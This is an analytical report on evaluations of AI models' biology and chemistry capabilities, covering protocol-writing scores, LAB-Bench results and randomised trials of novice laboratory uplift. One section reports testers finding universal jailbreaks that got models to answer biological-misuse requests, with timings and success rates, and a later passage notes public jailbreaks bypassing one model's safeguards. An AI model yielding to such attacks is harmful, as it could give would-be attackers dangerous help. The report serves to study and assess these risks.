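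A model that answers questions about single steps well may still plan a whole experiment badly. UK AISI first saw models write feasible protocols (scoring at least 5 out of 10) in late 2024. A year later, it reported that models could consistently produce detailed and accurate protocols for a range of complex tasks within seconds.

The published evidence comes from three tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. That is a small sample for generalising about laboratory science. UK AISI says the tasks are part of a larger suite, but readers cannot tell whether models did better or worse on the other tasks.

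The marks also depend on autograders, and the autograder in the petunia example was more lenient than the human experts. Leniency affects the results most near the pass mark, where a point or two decides whether a plan counts as feasible. The laboratory tests of some protocols are better evidence.

By December 2025, UK AISI had a human baseline for these tasks, which it had lacked in 2024, and it listed protocol writing among the tasks on which models outperformed PhD-level experts. In the text, it gave the experts' scores for the question sets but not for protocol writing. The comparison also does not show how much a model would help someone who could not have written the protocol alone. In a separate study, the institute found that non-experts were more likely to write a feasible protocol with a model than with the internet alone.

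Changing an existing protocol to suit a new experiment remained difficult for models in 2026. Sivakumar and Singhal (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work. A model had to propose a suitable change and allow for its effects on later steps. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5 did best with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Sivakumar and Singhal work for Benchling, which makes laboratory software, and their tasks cover ordinary biology. Their rubric differs from UK AISI's, so the percentages cannot be compared with its scores out of 10. The results do suggest that a model that can write a workable plan from scratch may still struggle to adapt one.

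### Designing a plasmid

In UK AISI's plasmid test, models struggled most with the longest task, designing a whole plasmid. For example, they joined the pieces of DNA in the wrong order. On the retrieval stage, they reached 100% on the easier version, which supplies the database references, and were still improving on the harder version, where a model has to work out which pieces it needs.

A model can score perfectly on one stage and still fail the whole task, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose a design has four stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at three of them but only 20% at the fourth, assembly. If the stages are independent, it completes the design in about 15% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Perfecting the other three stages would raise this only to 20%.

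UK AISI suggests that AI help might cut the time for plasmid design from weeks to days. This is an estimate, and the published results do not include a timed comparison. A saving this large is more plausible for a trained biologist, who could leave the searching to the model and correct the assembly herself, than for a beginner.

### Getting an answer past the safeguards

These scores describe what models could do when they answered, but UK AISI also tested whether they would refuse. In May 2024, it put openly harmful questions to four of its five models (all but Yellow). Without an attack on their safeguards, most models refused most of the time, though Green answered up to 28% of the institute's private set. When the testers used simple attacks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The same attacks did not substantially reduce the models' accuracy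 on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too. UK AISI did not say how many of the harmful questions were about chemistry or biology.

The 2025 report describes a search for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers found one for a leading system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The two methods worked almost equally well, with success rates of 98% and 89% on requests about biological misuse.

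The roughly 40-fold difference shows that a developer can make misuse much harder, but it compares only two systems, so it does not show that developers in general had done so. UK AISI found that basic, widely available methods still worked against some other recent systems, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to get past are a real obstacle for a novice, who would probably need far longer, but much less of one for a determined group with skilled members.

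### Biology and chemistry

UK AISI often reports results for chemistry and biology together, but most of the published evidence is about biology. Three of the four areas in the May 2024 test were biological. In the 2025 report, the plasmid test, all of the image tasks and two of the three protocol tasks are biological. The claim that models perform at expert level in chemistry is based on one set of written questions (including the troubleshooting subset) and one protocol task.

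UK AISI gives less detail about chemistry than about biology, even for the question set. It says that models outscored the experts by up to 60% on its open-ended questions and that chemistry was catching up with biology. The models' lead in chemistry was therefore smaller than 60%, so their best chemistry score was below about 77%.

"Catching up" refers to scores relative to the experts', so it does not mean that models knew less chemistry than biology. The chemistry experts had a higher baseline of 48%, so a model would need to beat their score by only 27% to match the best biology result of 61%. A slightly larger margin would give a higher absolute score than in biology, despite the much smaller relative gain.

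Newer evidence on chemistry comes from the United States, where the company Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026, a set of 600 questions it developed with the US institute. Models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISSI is the latest name of the institute called CAISI here). These are absolute scores on different questions, so they aren't evidence for or against the British result. They show that chemistry questions with possible harmful uses were still difficult for many models in 2026.

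The shortage of published evidence on chemistry is not reassuring, because UK AISI says the report contains only a subset of its chemical and biological tests. The institute may know much more about chemistry than it has published.

### An older generation of models

UK AISI does not say which models produced the chemical and biological scores in its 2025 report. The newest models the report could have covered are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It came out too early to include Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested in 2026. For those three, UK AISI published results on their cyber capabilities or their behaviour in simulated cyber attacks.

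UK AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, but its list of posts did not include a second one as of 25 November 2026. The only newer posts under its chemical and biological heading were two from 26 October 2026, both about specialised biological tools rather than the general-purpose models described above.

The 2025 scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) refers to continued, rapid progress in AI capabilities in recent months, but this describes AI in general and can't be converted into a new score for biology or chemistry.

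Some of the 2025 tests would be of little use for measuring that progress. Models had already scored 100% on the easier plasmid retrieval task, so no later model could improve on it. In biology troubleshooting, the best model was within about 16 percentage points of a perfect score. The general biology questions left more room for improvement, about 39 points. The complete plasmid design task would be even more informative, because models were still failing it when the report came out.

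## Do high scores mean that a novice gets real help?

A high score shows that a model can give good advice, but a novice still has to ask the right questions, spot the wrong answers and do the work by hand. UK AISI's studies with people suggest that frontier models helped non-experts a lot with writing laboratory protocols. The evidence that models help with the laboratory work is weaker. UK AISI reported its laboratory findings in only two sentences. The largest public trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant difference between novices with and without access to a model in how many completed its main set of tasks.

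### Writing a protocol with a model

In December 2025, UK AISI reported a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. Some used frontier models, while a comparison group had only the internet. The people with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

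This is more direct evidence of uplift than the scores of models working alone, but it doesn't show how much the people contributed. By late 2025 the best models could write feasible protocols themselves, so a participant might have done little more than copy the model's answer, and might not understand the protocol well enough to carry it out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also reports large gains. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better still. On one difficult test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between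 55% and 61% (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). Many of the novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or failed to recognise a good answer when they had one.

The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison group's resources. Scale AI reports that the models' advantage in its study did not hold on a long virology task. The company thinks this was probably because participants received a key reference paper, which left the models less to add. UK AISI's comparison group had only the internet, and a well-chosen set of papers might have narrowed the gap there too.

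### What 4.7 times the odds means

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If 10% of people succeed, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 0.52, which corresponds to a success rate of 34% (0.52 ÷ 1.52). The new success rate is 3.4 times as high as the old one, not 4.7 times. The higher the starting rate, the wider the gap between the two ratios, as the illustrative figures in the table show.

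| Success rate with only the internet | Success rate with a model | Range implied by the interval | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3% to 7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% | 1.9 |

UK AISI did not publish either group's success rate, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. The share of novices who have a feasible protocol after using a model ranges from less than 5% in the first row to three quarters in the last.

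Transformer reported that models made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. If more than about 21% of them did, the claim cannot be true, because 4.7 times that rate would be more than 100%.

Transformer also wrote that UK AISI had tested the capability in a wet lab. The institute did test some AI-generated protocols in a lab, to check that its rubric gave sensible scores, but it did not say that the non-experts in this study had written any of them or that a non-expert had carried one out.

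### UK AISI's laboratory studies

UK AISI also ran internal studies in which novices worked in a wet lab with help from a model. It reported that novices could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

The institute did not say how many people took part, what share of them succeeded, what the tasks were, which models they used or whether there was a comparison group without a model. For the protocol-writing study, it described the comparison group but did not give the group sizes or name the models.

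The confidence interval does give a clue to the size of the protocol-writing study. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

(ln 7.9 − ln 2.8) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.26.

In the simplest design, with two equal groups and one protocol per person, a standard error that small requires at least about 130 people in each group. The study could have had fewer participants if each wrote several protocols. Either way, the result is probably based on a few hundred protocols.

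UK AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory. As of 25 November 2026, its list of posts had no account of these studies. The institute has been more open about similar work in cyber security. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that UK AISI commissioned, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants.

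The missing comparison group matters most, because the novices who succeeded with a model might also have succeeded without one. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* nevertheless says models are helping non-experts do laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". To support that claim, the institute would need to show that similar people failed without a model. The same press release says the findings are not an assessment of real-world risk.

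The link between heavier use and success also does not prove that the models caused the success. The advice may well have helped, but keen participants might ask more questions and take more care at the bench. Success can also lead to more use, because someone whose experiment is going well has a next step to ask about, while someone whose experiment fails early may stop asking. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different amounts of access, but UK AISI did not report doing so.

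### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial run for Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

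The researchers gave 153 novices four hours of training in how to use a language model, then assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out how to do five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them to use the equipment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

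"Novice" here meant someone with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more at the start than the average member of the public.

The trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase in the chance of success.

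Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average.

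To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that models helped at all.

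They also split the four main tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the people with models than of those without got that far. So models probably helped people to start and to get further, even when they did not finish.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the main outcome. Its designers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed for a companion study, expected 12% and 27%. So few people finished in either group that one or two lucky participants can change the result. The low numbers also left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

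*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller pilot in which researchers asked people with no laboratory experience to carry out a common but complex procedure, using either OpenAI's o1 and the internet or the internet alone. This pilot was also too small to produce a statistically significant result.

### Where the novices got stuck

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A baker can tell from the feel of the dough whether it needs more water, but a recipe can describe this only roughly. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that instructions are the easy part of biology and that people learn the rest through repeated failure under a mentor. If she is right, improving written advice will help little.

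*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that relying on this barrier is dangerous and that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

The trial's results partly support both sides. Olvera uses pipetting, or measuring small volumes of liquid, as an example of a skill that looks simple but takes long practice. In the trial, so few people passed the pipetting test at first that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. But by the end, about four in five people in each group had passed it without a mentor. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks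 like.

Wrong advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The analysis focuses on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method on a computer before doing anything by hand.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, in their final attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The same 12 people succeeded, making the success rate among those 29 41%.

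So 27 of the 44 apparent failures at the bench had started with a bad plan. The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with the right plan, since people who chose it may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, the trial doesn't show that models gave good instructions and novices simply lacked the skill to follow them.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices could not easily catch such errors. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Their opinion of the models' help also fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

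### Do the results conflict?

The two sets of evidence mostly measure different steps. UK AISI's figure of 4.7 is for writing a protocol, while the main outcome of the Active Site trial required people to get three things to work in a laboratory. A model can greatly improve the plan without improving the laboratory results as much.

If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, or 19 of the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded. Even the top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices less with finishing this laboratory work than UK AISI found that models helped them with writing protocols.

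Novices in the trial also had some difficulties on paper. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because writing a protocol in ordinary language and choosing the correct DNA pieces are different tests of a model. In UK AISI's own earlier plasmid test, models could write feasible protocols but joined pieces in the wrong order. The novices ran into much the same weakness.

UK AISI's statement that novices "can succeed" with a model is also compatible with the trial. Some novices in Cambridge succeeded at hard tasks with models, but some in the comparison group succeeded without them, so the successes alone are not proof of uplift.

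The findings on heavier use look more like a real disagreement. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between model use and success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Each standard step up in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The trial measured use as the amount of text exchanged per session, while UK AISI did not say how it measured interaction. Both findings are also correlations. People in the trial may have asked for more help when they were struggling, which could hide a real benefit. In UK AISI's studies, enthusiasm could create the appearance of a benefit where there was none.

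### Real misuse and newer models

Neither body of evidence shows how likely it is that a novice could make a weapon. The Active Site trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish, and the virus they made is easier to produce than many others. The trial was also harder in some ways, because participants had 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined person might work for many months.

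The trial may also have underestimated what a more practised user could get from the same models. For example, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture, though models could by then give advice on photographs of experiments. Another of the trial's senior authors warns, in a post published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), that people may take time to learn to use a new model well, and that others may later build tools that make it more useful.

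Both sets of results are now old. UK AISI's studies can't have used anything newer than the models of late 2025, and most of the work in the trial took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that these models cope better with badly worded questions. The team expects that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but the prediction is based on checking the models' answers rather than watching new novices use them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, also involves no novices. It tests models, including GPT-6 Astra, on interpreting raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

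Trials with people lag behind new model releases. According to a METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The post recommends a new trial about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each model. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

If that follow-up found a large effect, the danger might still rise by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

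## What did the joint US-UK tests before release find?

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published two joint reports on models they had tested before release, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. Both models scored below human experts on most of the biology question sets. They did about as well as the experts at reading tables, and Sonnet slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software. Neither report includes a chemistry test.

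### Separate tests, American results

For the joint tests, US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on Sonnet and o1, and worked together on the methods and on what the findings meant. Both published their cyber security results. In biology, UK AISI wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", so all the published biology results come from US AISI. UK AISI gave no reason in either report, though it generally keeps sensitive findings private.

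These reports therefore don't show that UK AISI found models fell short of experts. UK AISI may have got quite different results from its own questions.

Both developers saw the institutes' findings before releasing their models, but the institutes didn't publish them until afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published that report on 18 December. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the American biology tests of o1.

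### The questions

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, is a public set of multiple-choice questions that Jon Laurent and colleagues released in 2024. The version US AISI used had 1,967 questions in eight categories. They cover biologists' desk work, such as interpreting a figure or finding the fault in a protocol, rather than textbook facts. US AISI noted that models already scored at or near expert level on many textbook-style tests, so a slightly higher score on one would reveal little. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level experts.

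US AISI used five of the eight categories for its main tests.

| Question set | Questions | What it covers | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | 2.0 points |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning molecular cloning in several steps | 8.7 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding laboratory protocols and fixing faults in them | 4.8 points |
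| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in biology papers | 3.7 points |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in biology papers | 3.2 points |

The last column uses the same standard error formula as before, with the standard deviation at its maximum of 0.5. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For CloningScenarios, where each question is worth 3 points, the interval could extend 17 points in each direction.

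US AISI considered SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA the most relevant to biological risk because they test skills needed for laboratory work with biological agents. The three categories it left out of the main tests require a model to look things up in papers, supplementary files or databases.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor, acknowledges that the original was simplified to suit the models of its time. The original used multiple choice to make marking easier, put DNA sequences directly in the question, and showed each figure on its own instead of inside a paper. A working biologist usually has to find the right file or figure first.

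### The tools and the comparison models

The human experts could use software for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter for these two sets, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts). For o1, it added a package for designing and simulating DNA assembly. US AISI did not expect such tools to help with the other three sets, so it tested the models on those without tools.

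With tools, a model works in a loop until it submits an answer or reaches its limit. It writes a command, the test software runs the command in an isolated environment and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. Tools help with sequence questions because a short program can accurately count a string of several hundred letters, where a language model can easily lose count. Before the full tests, US AISI's staff ran trials, read the logs to find common errors and adjusted the setup.

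They also ran the questions on models that were already public. For Sonnet, these were its June 2024 predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. The comparison helps show what a release would add. If a new model does no better than one people have used for months, its release probably changes little, at least for the skills tested.

In the Sonnet tests, the institutes tuned their prompts and tools mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, so the OpenAI models' scores may understate what those models could do. The institutes did this to avoid missing a large jump in the new model's ability.

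### Results against the experts

The reports show the biology scores as bar charts without printing the numbers, and describe the comparison with experts in words.

| Question set | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA without tools | Below experts | Below experts |
| SeqQA with tools | Slightly above experts | Below, but approaching experts |
| CloningScenarios without tools | Below experts | Below experts |
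| CloningScenarios with tools | Below experts | Below experts on average, level with them by vote over 20 trials |
| ProtocolQA | Below experts | Below experts |
| FigQA | Below experts | Below experts |
| TableQA | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |

Tools clearly improved both models' results on SeqQA. They had no clear effect on Sonnet's CloningScenarios results and only a marginal effect on o1's. One possible reason is that software can check a step in a cloning plan but cannot choose the plan. CloningScenarios also has so few questions that a real improvement of several points could go unnoticed.

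US AISI argued that where tools help, the score with tools is the better guide to both benefits and risks, because users often have similar software. Without tools, Sonnet would have scored below the experts on sequence questions, even though a user with ordinary software could have used it to get slightly better results than the experts.

Although o1 was the newer model, it did worse against the experts on SeqQA with tools than Sonnet had a month earlier. This is most likely because the early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and SeqQA was the set where tools helped most. The institutes did not offer this explanation themselves.

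Neither release was a large advance in biology over the models it was compared with. US AISI found o1 generally comparable to the best of them. Sonnet was also comparable to its reference models, except on SeqQA with tools, where it beat them all.

The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the model with tools as "at times exceeding" the expert baselines. In the full report, the model exceeded them on one question set, by a small margin. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further and warned that the result could mean the model would help malicious actors manipulate pathogens. It called the combination of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards terrible.

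The group was right about the safeguards, since US AISI got past Sonnet's built-in protections in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. The group's claim about pathogens goes well beyond the evidence. The questions in SeqQA are general, such as how long a piece of DNA will be after copying. The same model also did worse than the experts at planning cloning work and fixing protocols.

### The vote over 20 trials

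On CloningScenarios, US AISI asked o1 each question 20 times and scored only its most frequent answer. By this measure, which the report calls accuracy@20, o1 with tools matched the human experts.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question in 9 of 20 trials and spreads the other 11 across the three wrong options (4, 4 and 3). Its average score is 45%, but the right answer is the most common one, so voting gives it full marks. If it gave the same wrong answer 9 times and the right one 6 times, its average would be 30% and its score under voting would be zero. Voting therefore raises a model's score when its errors are scattered and lowers it when the model keeps making the same mistake.

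A user can apply this technique without knowing any biology, because it only involves counting answers. For many cyber tasks, the institutes instead counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts worked. That measure makes sense when the user can easily tell which attempt succeeded, but a novice with 20 different cloning plans usually can't tell which ones would work.

The vote's score is a reasonable estimate of how well a patient user could have done with o1 on questions of this kind. Voting costs 20 times as much to run, so US AISI did not try it on the 600 questions of SeqQA. But the institutes said their testing as a whole cost much less than paying people to do the same tasks, so a determined user could well afford to use voting.

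"Matched" is a loose description, because with only 33 questions o1's true score could have been well above or below the experts'. Laurent and colleagues also note caveats to the human baseline for this set.

### When the experts skipped a question

The experts who took LAB-Bench could choose "insufficient information" instead of an answer. US AISI made the models answer every question, which gave them extra marks for lucky guesses. To make the comparison fairer, it gave the experts the marks they could have expected from guessing at random on the questions they skipped.

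For example, suppose the experts face 100 questions with four choices each. They get 64 right and 16 wrong, and skip 20. Random guesses on those 20 would earn 5 marks on average, so their adjusted score is

(64 + 20 × ¼) ÷ 100 = 69%.

A model then has to score 69% to match them, rather than 64%.

The adjustment probably understates the experts' score a little, because they could often rule out some of the options. If they could eliminate two of the four on every skipped question, guessing would earn them 10 marks and their score would be 74%. A model that scored 71% would then be behind the experts, not ahead. This matters most where the two scores are close, as with Sonnet on SeqQA.

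US AISI also repeated the original LAB-Bench experiment, in which models could skip questions and had no tools. It reported three figures:

- *Coverage* is the share of questions attempted. In the example, the experts' coverage is 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, here 64 of 80, or 80%.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly, here 64%. It equals coverage multiplied by precision.

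The models generally attempted fewer questions than the experts and were less precise on those they attempted. Part of the gap arose because the experts could often use tools that the models lacked in this version of the test.

### Taking away the answer choices

To see how much the answer choices had helped the models, US AISI rewrote five types of SeqQA question for the o1 report so that the model had to produce the answer itself. There were 40 questions of each type. They asked for:

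- an amino acid in the protein that a DNA sequence encodes
- the number of stretches in a sequence that could encode proteins of a certain size
- the length of the piece of DNA that a copying reaction would produce
- the lengths of the fragments left after enzymes cut a sequence
- the number of those fragments.

US AISI chose these because each has one unambiguous answer, so a computer can mark it. Staff also read the transcripts to check that the conversion had worked.

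Scores generally fell for both o1 and the other models. Some fall is inevitable when the answer choices are removed, because models lose the marks they got from lucky guesses. A model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses the rest will score about 70% with four choices per question, but only 60% without them.

The multiple-choice options had also hidden small errors. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. A model that calculated 380 could have picked 379 as the nearest option. In another case, o1 gave fragment lengths of 50, 876 and 74, when the key had 49, 876 and 75. Both sets add up to 1,000, so o1 had the right number of cuts but placed each one letter too far along.

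The exception was counting fragments, where o1 and several other models did about as well without the answer choices. US AISI's explanation was that a model either finds where the enzymes cut or it doesn't, so seeing the choices helps little.

The lower scores are a better guide to whether a model can do the work unaided, but they may still understate how useful it is, because US AISI marked one-letter errors as wrong whether or not they would matter in practice. An expected length that is off by one letter would make little difference to many experiments, while a one-letter error in a design that depends on the exact sequence could ruin the design.

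### Limits of the two reports

US AISI tested practical research skills that are also part of ordinary biology. It did not test knowledge of biological weapons or help with clearly dangerous work, so a model's LAB-Bench score, whether low or high, does not prove that it lacks or has such knowledge.

The problems with o1 went beyond the sequence questions. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they made further fixes and ran everything again. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher, and made no claims about other versions of o1. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

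The tools were basic as well. US AISI expected that web search, access to scientific papers and software tailored to the questions could raise the scores. It also expected real users to discover techniques that its staff had not found in a limited test period. All of these limits suggest that the tests understated what the models could do.

US AISI wrote that it was still uncertain how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risk. It had no data from laboratory studies showing that models helped people with relevant tasks, and it called for such studies and for better question sets. It considered multiple-choice tests most informative when a model does much worse than experts. Once a model matches experts, testers need other methods to find out whether it can help someone in a laboratory.

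Both reports also carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release.

### Why the British results looked different

In May 2024, UK AISI reported that most of the five models it tested answered biology and chemistry questions about as well as people with PhDs. Six months later, US AISI found that newer models scored below experts on most of LAB-Bench. Models had not got worse, so differences between the tests must explain the gap.

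The British and US tests differed mainly in the skills they measured. The British questions mainly tested whether a model could recall and explain specialist knowledge, which language models do well. LAB-Bench tests whether a model can use information in front of it, by reading a graph, tracking exact positions in a sequence or spotting the fault in a protocol. US AISI remarked that models were at or near expert level on many knowledge tests, which agrees with the British result, and it chose LAB-Bench to measure something other than knowledge.

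The experts also worked under different conditions. Those in the British test could search the web for up to an hour on each question, and those answering two of the LAB-Bench sets had specialist software. Markers in the British test could give partial credit, whereas LAB-Bench answers are marked either right or wrong.

These differences do not fully explain the results on troubleshooting, which both institutes tested. UK AISI later reported that a model first beat the institute's experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. Yet at the end of that year, US AISI found that both Sonnet and o1 did worse than experts on ProtocolQA.

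One reason is that the expert baselines differ. The British experts averaged 44% on troubleshooting, while a published expert baseline for the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA is 79%. A model that scored 60% on both tests would beat the British experts by 16 points and trail the ProtocolQA experts by 19.

The format cannot be the whole reason, however, because models still scored below the experts on OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA in August 2025. The kind of fault may matter too. ProtocolQA uses published protocols altered to include an error, so a model has to notice one wrong detail in a long text, whereas UK AISI's troubleshooting questions cover common experimental faults, which a model may have read about many times.

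In the 2024 tests, the models were about as good as PhD-level scientists at answering specialist questions in words, but worse than them at most of the practical desk work in LAB-Bench.

### LAB-Bench since 2024

By early 2026, Laurent and colleagues reported that models scored close to the maximum or above human level on several of the original benchmark's question sets. Models had passed the human score on CloningScenarios, where Sonnet and o1 had trailed the experts on average. Questions that require looking something up in a biological database were still hard.

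Laurent and colleagues therefore built LABBench2, which has more than 1,900 tasks. It drops the multiple-choice format, and many tasks require the model to find the right paper or work from a file. The models they tested scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the corresponding parts of the original benchmark.

The new cloning test shows how much harder the tasks have become. In CloningScenarios, a model answered multiple-choice questions, each about one aspect of a project, whereas in the replacement it must design the whole procedure and choose all the components. Software then simulates the procedure to check whether it would produce the right DNA. The new test has only 14 tasks, so its scores are even less precise than those from the original 33 questions.

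Some of the American findings from 2024 still applied. Tools substantially raised scores on sequence and cloning tasks and narrowed the differences between models. Technical faults could also distort comparisons. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the right file types through the interface the testers used, which artificially lowered its scores on tasks that supplied sequences as files.

All models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence themselves. The lower scores on LABBench2 are therefore partly because models failed to find information, rather than because they failed to understand the biology. A user can remove that obstacle by finding the right file and giving it to the model.

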